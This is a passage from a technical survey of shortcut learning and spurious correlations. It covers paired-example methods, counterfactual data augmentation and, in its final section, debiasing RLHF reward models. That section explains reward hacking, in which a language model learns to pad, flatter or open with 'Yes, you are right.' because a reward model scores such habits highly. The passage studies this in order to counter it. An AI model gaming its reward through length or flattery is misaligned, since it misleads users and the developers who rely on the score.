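| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversary | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| MINE | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

Distance correlation helped little on the X-rays until the researchers also rebalanced the data. The problem is again marginal invariance. If disease and sex agree 95% of the time, a perfect vector for disease and a perfect vector for sex are strongly dependent, so the penalty discourages the desired solution. Rebalancing removes that conflict. MINE did well without rebalancing, which this argument does not explain, but it was slow. On a third dataset, of handwritten digits, it took 501 minutes, compared with 3 for distance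 correlation with rebalancing.

A third version of $D$, the MMD loss, separated the vectors badly. With rebalancing, the filter could still be read from the disease vector 96% of the time. Müller and Berens suggest that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their formula compares the distribution of $z_1$ with that of $z_2$. Two identical copies of one vector have the same distribution, so the formula would count them as separated even though they are completely dependent.

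For the X-rays, splitting the representation barely improved accuracy beyond what rebalancing had already achieved. But it left much less information about the confounder in the disease vector, which matters if someone later trains another classifier on that vector. These results cover one known confounder, and each vector had only two dimensions.

Another approach changes the classifier and keeps the representation fixed. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) starts from a disentangled representation and treats the dimensions that correlate most strongly with the label as likely shortcuts. It adds noise to those dimensions during training so that the classifier learns not to depend on them. This would correctly identify the artifact as the shortcut in the 90%/95% example, but it would wrongly identify the core feature as the shortcut if that feature were the better predictor.

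### Learning from imperfect pairs

Real pairs rarely match perfectly. PLISM's scanner pairs show the same slice of tissue, but a slice takes only one stain, so the stain pairs come from neighbouring slices, which have similar structure but different cells. Training a model to ignore every difference between neighbouring slices may teach it to ignore some real biology, a risk that SPECTRA acknowledges. The mismatch between slices may also partly explain why the models found matches less often across stains than across scanners.

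Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, study how much such noise matters. Their method works on the fixed representations of an existing model:

1. For each pair $j$, subtract one representation from the other to get a difference $\delta_j$.
2. Average the products of these differences over all $k$ pairs: $\;M = \frac1k\sum_j \delta_j\delta_j^\top$.
3. Find the $r$ directions in which the differences are largest, which are the leading eigenvectors of $M$.
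4. Remove those directions from every representation and train a classifier on what remains.

GRIT deletes directions, as linear erasure does, but it finds them without labels for the disease or the scanner. In the earlier example, LEACE turned the representation $(c, s)$ of clouding and scanner into $(c - 0.72s,\, 0)$ because the two were correlated. If each patient in a small group is scanned on both machines, subtracting one scan's representation from the other cancels the clouding and leaves $(0, 2)$ for every patient. GRIT then removes only $s$ and returns $(c, 0)$.

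#### Random noise

Now suppose that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects both numbers in every difference, the clouding and the scanner. The average product becomes approximately

$$M \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The scanner is still by far the largest direction, so GRIT finds it. With 25 pairs, the estimated direction would typically be off by about 3 degrees, and with 2,500 pairs by about 0.3 degrees. Bai and colleagues prove that with $k$ pairs the error generally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$, and that it depends on how large the noise is relative to the variation along the weakest nuisance direction. GRIT can therefore miss the contrast even with ten thousand pairs, if they all vary the brightness strongly and the contrast barely at all.

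A more common way to use pairs is a consistency penalty, which adds the squared difference between the two predictions to the training loss. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, this equals $\lambda\, w^\top M w$, or in the example

$$\lambda\,(0.25\,w_c^2 + 4.25\,w_s^2).$$

A larger $\lambda$ suppresses the scanner more but also penalises the clouding. GRIT sets the scanner's weight to exactly zero and leaves the clouding's weight unchanged.

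Bai and colleagues tested both methods on representations from CLIP. They made 256 pairs for the coloured digits by showing the same digit in both colours, and 240 for Waterbirds by pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds.

| Training method | Coloured digits: without pairs → penalty → GRIT | Waterbirds, worst group: without pairs → penalty → GRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.0% → 57.2% → 67.9% | 52.7% → 66.8% → 70.1% |
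| IRM | 59.9% → 61.3% → 70.3% | 47.8% → 77.9% → 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 30.9% → 61.5% → 68.0% | 79.8% → 81.7% → 81.9% |

GRIT improved all eight training methods on both datasets, and it beat the penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. On Waterbirds, pairs added only 2 points to group DRO, which already used a background label for every training image. Pairs are thus most useful when those labels are missing, although this experiment still used background labels in validation to choose settings.

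The pairs in that table were clean because the researchers made them. They tested noise separately by adding it to artificial features. With few pairs, the penalty was competitive with GRIT, but with 4,096 pairs, GRIT reached 80.0% and the penalty 71.4%. We don't yet know how well these results carry over to errors like those in PLISM's neighbouring slices, which may be larger in some directions than others.

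#### Systematic errors

The guarantee also assumes that the errors in the pairs average out to zero. Suppose every patient has the first scan on scanner A and the second on scanner B, a few days into treatment, when the clouding has fallen by 0.5. Every difference is then $(0.5, 2)$. GRIT removes that direction, and all that remains of the representation is the score

$$0.97\,c - 0.24\,s.$$

The score now shifts by 0.49 when a patient moves from one scanner to the other, and collecting more pairs does not help. Scanning half the patients on scanner B first would fix this, because the effect of treatment would then cancel out across pairs.

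Incomplete records of what changed cause a similar problem. In one experiment, Locatello and colleagues gave an older method a record of only one cause that differed within each pair, though others often differed too. The method treated all the others as shared and did markedly worse. Their own method doesn't need such records because it estimates the shared causes for each pair.

#### Nuisances that the pairs do not vary

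Pairs teach a model nothing about a nuisance that stays the same in all of them. Bai and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car. They kept the total at 256 pairs and varied what the pairs changed. The middle columns give the accuracy when one of the two clues no longer fits the car:

| Pairs | Misleading background | Misleading object | Worst group |
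|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 that change the background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 256 that change the object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |

With pairs that changed only the background, the model became more vulnerable to a misleading object than it had been without any pairs. It had lost the background as a clue and seems to have relied more on the object. The same could happen at a hospital that pairs scans from two machines but always processes them with the same software.

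A few pairs can be enough if they target the right nuisance. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) often uses pairs amounting to less than 3% of the training data and adds a corrective update whenever the model treats the two members of a pair differently. Comparing any model's predictions for the same patient on two scanners can also show whether it relies on the scanner, as long as the patient did not change between the scans.

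## Training on edited examples

Editing can supply a matched pair when nobody can collect one. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, suggest it for cases where an expert can name the feature that should not matter, such as medical equipment visible on an X-ray. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Set the suspected artifact in each training example to a random value, and keep the label.
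2. Check that the edit left the core feature alone. If it turned a landbird into a waterbird, the label is now wrong.
3. Train the model on the edited version $\tilde x$, with a penalty for answering differently on the original $x$.

Alavi uses the loss

$$-\log p(y \mid \tilde x) + \mu\,\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\big),$$

where the KL term is zero if the model gives both versions the same probabilities.

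In the 90%/95% example, randomising the artifact in every input reduces its weight to 0, just as rebalancing does. Editing only half the inputs leaves the artifact's agreement with the label at 72.5% and its weight at 0.97, which is why Alavi recommends editing every input.

An editor can instead change the core feature and the label but leave the artifact alone. If each of 1,000 examples gets a copy edited this way, the artifact agrees with the label in 950 originals and 50 copies, again half of the total. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) made both kinds of edit to images in which people had marked the object, and reported higher accuracy when spurious correlations no longer held.

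### Edits by people

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" and "worst" to "wildest" in the description of a scene. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%. Workers also rewrote premises or hypotheses from SNLI to fit each of the other two labels. Three other people checked each new pair, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. Each review took about five minutes to revise, and the whole project cost $10,778.

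A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on new originals but 51.0% on revised ones, about the same as guessing. It had learned, for example, to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers who revised the reviews had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data they appear about equally often with both labels. Training on both versions raised accuracy to 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revisions. Training on the same number of unedited reviews gave 85.1% on originals and 54.3% on revisions.

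The gain on revised reviews could partly come from learning how the workers write. BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits left a signature of their own. Tests on other kinds of text are therefore more informative:

| BERT's training data (3,400 reviews) | Amazon reviews | Tweets | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| Originals and revisions | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

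The edits also weakened the annotation artifacts in SNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on an equally large mix of original and revised pairs. Always choosing the most common label scores 34.7%. Rewriting a premise gives the same hypothesis a different label, so the hypothesis's wording predicts the label less well.

### Why the record is mixed

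Later studies often found no benefit from training on edited examples. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace this to edits that change only some of the core features. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and a worker turns the hypothesis "the two children are eating something" into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, just as an artifact would, so the model learns to ignore it. It may then miss that "the three children are eating something" contradicts the premise.

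In a linear model where the core features and the artifact are equally strong, Joshi and He prove that label-changing edits do more harm than good if they cover less than about 77% of the core signal. They also fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edits of a single type. The model whose edits inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation, compared with 69.3% on the negation edits for a model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MultiNLI.

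Edited SNLI data helped on MultiNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, because a larger unedited sample covers more core features. Better pretraining also removed the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

The edits even strengthened one original artifact. A larger share of hypotheses with a negation word were labelled "contradiction" in the edited data than in the original. On MultiNLI examples where a negation word appears without a contradiction, models trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on unedited data.

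Edits that keep the label avoid the problem with "two" and "eating", because every core feature stays with its label. However, someone has to identify the artifact before making these edits, whereas the workers who rewrote film reviews to reverse their sentiment did not have to know that "horror" was an artifact.

### Edits by machines

Human edits are expensive, and people tend to repeat the same few changes. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer et al., 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews to express the opposite sentiment, allowing larger changes than a minimal edit. In some settings, training on these rewrites worked better than training on human edits.

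Edited examples can be biased even when they read fluently. An editor who rewrites a review as if someone else had written it has to guess things that the text does not reveal. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) proves that if the editor always uses the most likely guess instead of considering every possibility, a model trained on the edits may not be counterfactually invariant.

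Other methods edit whatever the model relies on, whether or not it is an artifact. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) find the image regions whose removal pushes the model towards a competing class, fill them with blurred or averaged pixels, and train on both the original and edited images. This encourages a model that recognises swans by their heads to use the neck and wings too. They report an 18% gain for a CLIP model on ImageNet-R. But the method discourages exclusive reliance on a core feature as much as on an artifact, so it is better suited to broadening the evidence a model uses than to removing a particular shortcut.

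### Several artifacts at once

Real data usually contain more than one artifact, and fixing one can make another look worse. Alavi's theory explains why. It gives each feature a salience, which for logistic regression with unlimited data is the log-odds that the feature agrees with the label. (If the training data contain no exceptions at all, the square of the feature's scale takes its place.) Call an artifact aligned when it points to the correct label, reversed when it points to the wrong one, and treated when training has randomised it. For a group of inputs whose core feature is correct, the margin is

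$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{aligned, untreated}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\text{reversed, untreated}} s_j,$$

and the model classifies the group correctly exactly when $M > 0$.

Suppose the core has a salience of 1.5, while a background and a watermark have 2 each. The core then agrees with the label about 82% of the time, and each artifact about 88% of the time.

| Group | Nothing treated | Background treated | Both treated |
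|---|---|---|---|
| Both aligned | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Background reversed | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Watermark reversed | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both reversed | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Treating the background makes the model misclassify the group with a reversed watermark. The model had classified those inputs correctly only because the background cancelled out the watermark, and it gives the watermark no more weight than before. The worst margin still rises from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that treating another artifact always raises the worst margin, so worst-group accuracy in this model can never fall. Not every artifact needs to be treated, because all groups are classified correctly once the core's salience exceeds the total salience of the untreated artifacts. Treating the most salient artifacts first achieves this with the fewest edits.

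#### Evidence from cars and birds

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, had documented this pattern before there was a theory for it. They built UrbanCars, where city and country cars appear with a matching background 95% of the time and, independently, with a matching object 95% of the time. Group DRO can balance the artifacts for which it has labels. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both clues mislead:

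| Artifact labels given to group DRO | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Labelling one artifact more than doubled the loss from the other, but the last column improved every time, as expected from the theory. A partial fix would look worse than it is on a benchmark that included only the two middle columns.

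Methods that infer the artifact from a model's mistakes have the same problem. After one pass through the data, the ordinary model relied mostly on the background, and after a second pass it relied on the object more than before. Just Train Twice, one such method, therefore reduced the background gap and widened the object gap when its first model was trained for one pass, and did the opposite when that model was trained for two.

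Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested. Editing the texture or background of training images seemed to increase reliance on the watermark, as adding it to test images then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But the test set has only 50 carton images, so that difference is three images. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy slightly more after the texture edits and slightly less after the background edits. These results are much weaker evidence than those from UrbanCars.

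The paper's remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit, plus a classifier that sets the weight given to each layer's output on a given image. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three accuracy losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

Alavi tested the theory on bird photographs with two artifacts, the background and a watermark. Treating one artifact lowered accuracy for birds with only the other reversed, from 97.3% to 93.5% when the background was treated and from 91.9% to 86.2% when the watermark was treated. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% with neither treated to 93.4% with the background treated and 98.2% with both treated.

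The theory was less exact for photographs of cats and dogs with four artifacts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. It predicts no change for groups whose reversed artifacts have all been treated already, but these groups lost 8.5 points on average. The network sometimes misidentified the animal, and before treatment, aligned artifacts had still led it to the correct label.

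#### Does treating one artifact help with others?

In a larger version with eight artifacts, Alavi treated four and measured accuracy on groups where only untreated artifacts were reversed. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on average, and none of the 15 groups improved significantly. By contrast, Stojnić and colleagues found that a layer trained to hide JPEG settings also reduced the effect of resizing and camera type.

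The likely reason is that JPEG compression and resizing both leave fine pixel-level traces, which a network can detect with the same features, whereas a corner patch and a tint share no such features. The two studies also measured different things, since the camera study did not make several artifacts compete to predict the label. Alavi concludes that the experiment rules out transfer to untreated artifacts, but results from marks that were added separately don't support such a broad conclusion.

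### How many bad edits are too many?

A bad edit changes the core feature but keeps the old label, so bad edits weaken the core in the same way as random errors in it. Let $p$ be how often the core agrees with the label without them, and $\delta$ the share of edits that are bad. In the worst group, all the untreated artifacts oppose the core. Together they are as strong as a single artifact that agrees with the label at the rate

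$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}, \qquad R = \sum_{\text{untreated}} \ln\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j},$$

where $\rho_j$ is how often artifact $j$ agrees. The core has to agree more often than $s$, so every group is correct only if

$$\delta < \frac{p - s}{2p - 1}.$$

If the core feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and one untreated artifact agrees 80% of the time, training tolerates up to 17% bad edits. Adding a second untreated artifact that agrees 70% of the time raises $s$ to about 0.90 and lowers the tolerance to 5%. Treating every artifact raises the tolerance to 50%.

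Unequal class sizes lower these limits. For the bird photographs, Alavi first predicted tolerances of 10% with only the background treated and 50% with both artifacts treated, but both predictions were too high. Only 21% of the images belonged to the smaller class, and correcting for this gave tolerances of 3% and 21%, which matched the results. Alavi derived the correction after the first predictions had failed. With only the background treated, 5% bad edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

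A single bad edit can ruin worst-group accuracy if the untreated artifacts match the label in every training example and the model trains until it fits everything. Suppose an edit turns a landbird into a waterbird but keeps the land background and the label "landbird". The result looks just like a waterbird on land, so a model that fits it will misclassify real waterbirds on land. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one such edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. One genuine waterbird on land would prevent the model from ignoring the core entirely, and a penalty on large weights also helps. The consistency penalty increases the harm because it trains the model to give the same answer for two different birds. With 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with this penalty and 96.9% without it.

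### Choosing and checking edits in practice

Alavi's full procedure, PEEL, starts with a list of candidate edits and repeats these steps:

1. Apply each edit to held-out examples, keeping only those that an automatic checker accepts.
2. Measure how much the edit changes the model's score, and compare this with harmless edits such as flipping or cropping the image.
3. Audit about 50 accepted examples of each influential edit. Drop the edit if the upper confidence limit for its share of bad examples exceeds 15%.
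4. Retrain with the remaining edits, and stop when no candidate changes the score more than the harmless edits do.

Measuring the score matters because several artifacts can mask one another's effects. With eight artifacts in each image, changing one rarely changed the predicted class, so a test that counted changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs. The audit also improved PEEL's result on the worst group of the two-artifact birds, from 85.6% to 98.2%.

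An extended version, MD-PEEL, generates its own list of candidates. It compares images that the model gets wrong or barely right with those the model classifies most confidently, and uses captions to describe how the settings differ. This correctly suggested the background and the watermark for the birds, and gender for CelebA. However, the original test was too easy to pass. Of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one land background with another, 10 also passed. Alavi fixed this by using such placebos as the comparison.

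The quality of the edits made a large difference. Exact edits are possible when a benchmark's images consist of separate layers, so that software can swap the background without touching the bird. Generated edits come from an image model that follows written instructions. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | MD-PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits | Best method with group labels |
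|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with two artifacts | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one background per class | 55.1% | – | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, several backgrounds per class | 34.1% | – | 46.5% | 44.1% |

(Spawrious is a set of computer-generated dog pictures in which the background predicts the breed.)

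The exact edits show the method's best case, because MD-PEEL chose from operations that could build the benchmark, and nobody has such operations for ordinary photographs. The generated edits rarely damaged the object (at most 0.3% of the time), but only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the background to the other type. Most of the failed edits changed the image too little. On CelebA, the audit removed the direct gender edit in one run, and the other two runs kept no edits.

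*ShortcutProbe*, which uses neither edits nor group labels, also outperformed generated edits in the same experiments on Waterbirds (85.6%), UrbanCars (88.5%) and CelebA (82.4%). Generated edits did better on Spawrious.

Automatic checkers can miss obvious damage to an image. Alavi also trained a network to generate edits, and it learned to paint over the object. CLIP, which checked the edits, accepted 79% to 92% of them.

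### What the certificate bounds

PEEL ends with a statistical guarantee for the finished model, whatever its architecture. A prediction on a valid edited input can be wrong only if the prediction on the original was wrong or the edit changed it. The error rate on edited data is therefore at most

$$\text{error on originals} + \max_t \frac{\text{share of predictions that edit } t \text{ changes}}{1 - \bar\delta_t},$$

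plus allowances for sampling error, where $\bar\delta_t$ is the audit's upper limit on the share of bad edits of type $t$. If a model is wrong on 2% of originals, the most influential edit changes 3% of predictions and at most 10% of those edits are bad, the bound is $2\% + 3\%/0.9 \approx 5.3\%$ before the allowances.

The bound covers the original data, data after any one of the tested edits, and mixtures of these. It does not cover artifacts that nobody edited or combinations of edits. It also does not cover groups in which an artifact is reversed, because it limits only an average, and the model can do much worse than average on a small group.

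The certificate also requires data that was not used to choose the edits, and a checker whose decisions do not depend on the content of the image. If the checker tends to reject the valid edits that would have changed the model's answer, the certificate can look good even when the model relies on the artifact. On the bird photographs, the bound was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. For the cats and dogs, the bound averaged 40% and the measured error was 27%.

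## Training reward models that ignore the evaluator's habits

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers use to teach a language model what a good answer is. People or other AI models compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they preferred. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the evaluators tend to choose long or flattering answers, the reward model can learn that habit, just as an X-ray model can learn to recognise the hospital an image came from. The harm can be greater here because the language model then learns to produce whatever raises its score, which researchers call reward hacking.

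### How a habit enters the score

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that the evaluator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

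Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the evaluator chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. This is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers. The loss does not distinguish good reasons for a choice from bad ones, so any difference that helps predict the choice can affect the score.

Suppose evaluators compare 200 pairs of answers. Each pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and one of the two is 100 words longer:

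| | Chose the correct answer | Chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer | 90 | 10 |
| Correct answer is shorter | 40 | 60 |

Let $c$ be the points for being correct and $l$ the points for an extra 100 words. The formula fits both rows exactly when

$$c + l = \ln\frac{90}{10} \approx 2.20, \qquad c - l = \ln\frac{40}{60} \approx -0.41,$$

which gives $c \approx 0.90$ and $l \approx 1.30$. Length outweighs correctness, even though the evaluators chose the correct answer in 130 of the 200 pairs. If the score rises steadily with length, 69 words of padding make up for being wrong.

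Training the language model on these scores makes the problem worse. Developers usually maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$. The ideal solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A long wrong answer scores 0.41 points higher than a short correct one. Evaluators preferred the long wrong answer by only 60 to 40, but with $\beta = 0.1$, a model that used to write the two equally often would end up writing it about 58 times as often as the short correct one.

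### Habits that researchers have measured

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five habits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one habit, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, which kept most traces of the rewriting from affecting the comparison. For each habit, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

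The four reward models differed from the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons on average, and in more than half of those about jargon or vagueness. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The reward models were also close to people on flattery, but three general-purpose language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

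All four reward models had learned from the same preference data, so the team looked for the habits in 2,500 examples from that data. When only one of two answers used a list, evaluators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the five habits had an average correlation of $-0.12$ with people's choices and $+0.36$ with the reward models' choices.

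Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data. That is plausible, but these measurements show only which answer scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that reproduced the 54.4% preference for jargon exactly would score an answer with jargon just 0.18 points higher, yet it would choose that answer every time the two were otherwise equal.

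Some artifacts predict the preferred answer without the prompt, much as the wording of a hypothesis can reveal its label without the premise. In 2025, Tianqi Liu and colleagues proposed RRM, a training method that targets these artifacts by adding comparisons that do not depend on the prompt. Training a reward model on the answers alone would show how strong the artifacts are in a given dataset, measured by how far its accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing.

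### AI judges and related models

When the evaluator is a language model, its habits can match those of the model that wrote the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then used the three large models as judges to compare the students.

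Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge. Their preference leakage score simplifies to

$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii} - W_{ij}}{W_{ii} + W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - W_{ji}}{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}\right),$$

which is positive when judges favour the students that learned from their own answers. These are averages over two benchmarks:

| The two teachers, also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
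|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score would be 23.6% if each student won about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other teacher. GPT-4o and Llama may not be neutral despite the near-zero scores in the last row, because the score detects only differences between judges and the two may rate similar answers highly.

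The bias was strongest for the smallest students and grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data. Li and colleagues also warn about judges that are derived from the teacher or belong to the same model family. Their experiments concern evaluation, but a developer who used such a judge to label preference pairs would probably pass its bias on to the reward model.

Reward models also inherit traits from their base language models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, whichever preference data they used. They also used 17 reward models to train the language model Tulu 3 8B, and the results were much worse when the reward model came from a different lineage than Tulu, even if it scored well on the benchmark.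 This may be because reward models favour text like their base model's own or because they judge unfamiliar text less reliably, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Training on edited answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues counter a habit by adding training pairs in which the answer showing it is rejected. They take pairs where neither answer shows the habit, have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and keep the original preference.

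In the worked example, each new pair would have a short correct answer beating a long wrong one. Adding 500 of them changes the second row of the table to 540 against 60. The odds are then 9 to 1 in both rows, so length gets a weight of zero. With fewer new pairs, the reward model would still favour length, and with more, it would penalise length.

The method reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it overcorrected for lists, where disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, where it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery slightly less, so discouraging both moved them away from human preferences. Adding the habit to some of the preferred answers as well would teach a model to ignore the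 habit rather than penalize it.

#### Pairs built from causal rubrics

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the qualities that should matter, so nobody has to list the habits that should not. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. Ask a language model which qualities make an answer to the prompt good, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. Have it rewrite an answer so that one quality gets better or worse, and label the better version as preferred.
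3. Attach an unrelated question to a pair of answers and label the pair a tie.
4. Keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on them together with the original data.

For a tie, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest when $\Delta = 0$. Neither answer addresses the unrelated question, so the pair differs mainly in features such as length and style, and the tie discourages the model from rewarding them. However, a flexible model could learn to check relevance first and then reward length only in relevant answers.

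Crome scored 85.5% on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, with Gemma 2 9B as the base model, compared with 83.5% for RRM and 79.1% for ordinary training. It beat RRM by 10.9 points on safety but was 3.3 points worse on difficult chat questions. In another set-up, which compared two answers directly, Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that left the meaning unchanged.

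Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the number of training pairs needed grows slowly with the number of irrelevant features. The proof assumes that changing a quality never changes one of those features. Real edits break this assumption, since making an answer clearer can also change its length. The ties are meant to compensate for these side effects.

### Penalising dependence on a habit

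Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance, so that changing only the length of an answer would leave its score the same. Since they lack such edited answers, they enforce a statistical condition that invariance implies. They sort answers into bins by length or another named habit, and penalise differences between the distributions of scores in different bins:

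$$-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r), P_{m'}(r)\big).$$

$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, which other methods use to match hospitals. The marginal version compares all answers, while the conditional version compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

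The team tested both penalties on an artificial habit. They put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen answer with 80% probability and at the start of the rejected one otherwise. They then trained a language model on each reward model's scores and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%. This measure is lenient, because a prompt does not count if even one of its 50 answers lacks the phrase.

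The conditional penalty suits this experiment because the label determined where the phrase went. When the evaluators' habit affects the label instead, as in the worked example, the marginal penalty is better. In that example, half of the long answers and half of the short answers are correct, so a reward model that scores only correctness satisfies marginal invariance. But among the chosen answers, 60% of the long ones and 80% of the short ones are correct, because evaluators chose some wrong answers partly for their length. The conditional penalty would therefore penalize the reward model we want.

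Other results are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues also trained language models to classify reviews after making every positive training review mention a particular concept, such as food or music. On Yelp reviews, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 59–79% to 97–99%. On IMDB film reviews, it lowered accuracy from 70–78% to 55–69%, while the marginal penalty raised it to 85–90%. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

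#### Several habits at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise the squared correlation between the reward and several features together. Simple rules measure length and vocabulary variety, while GPT-4o rates other features from 0 to 10. Their method, PRISM, also requires a slightly larger score gap between two answers with similar values of these features, which puts more emphasis on pairs that the shortcuts do not distinguish.

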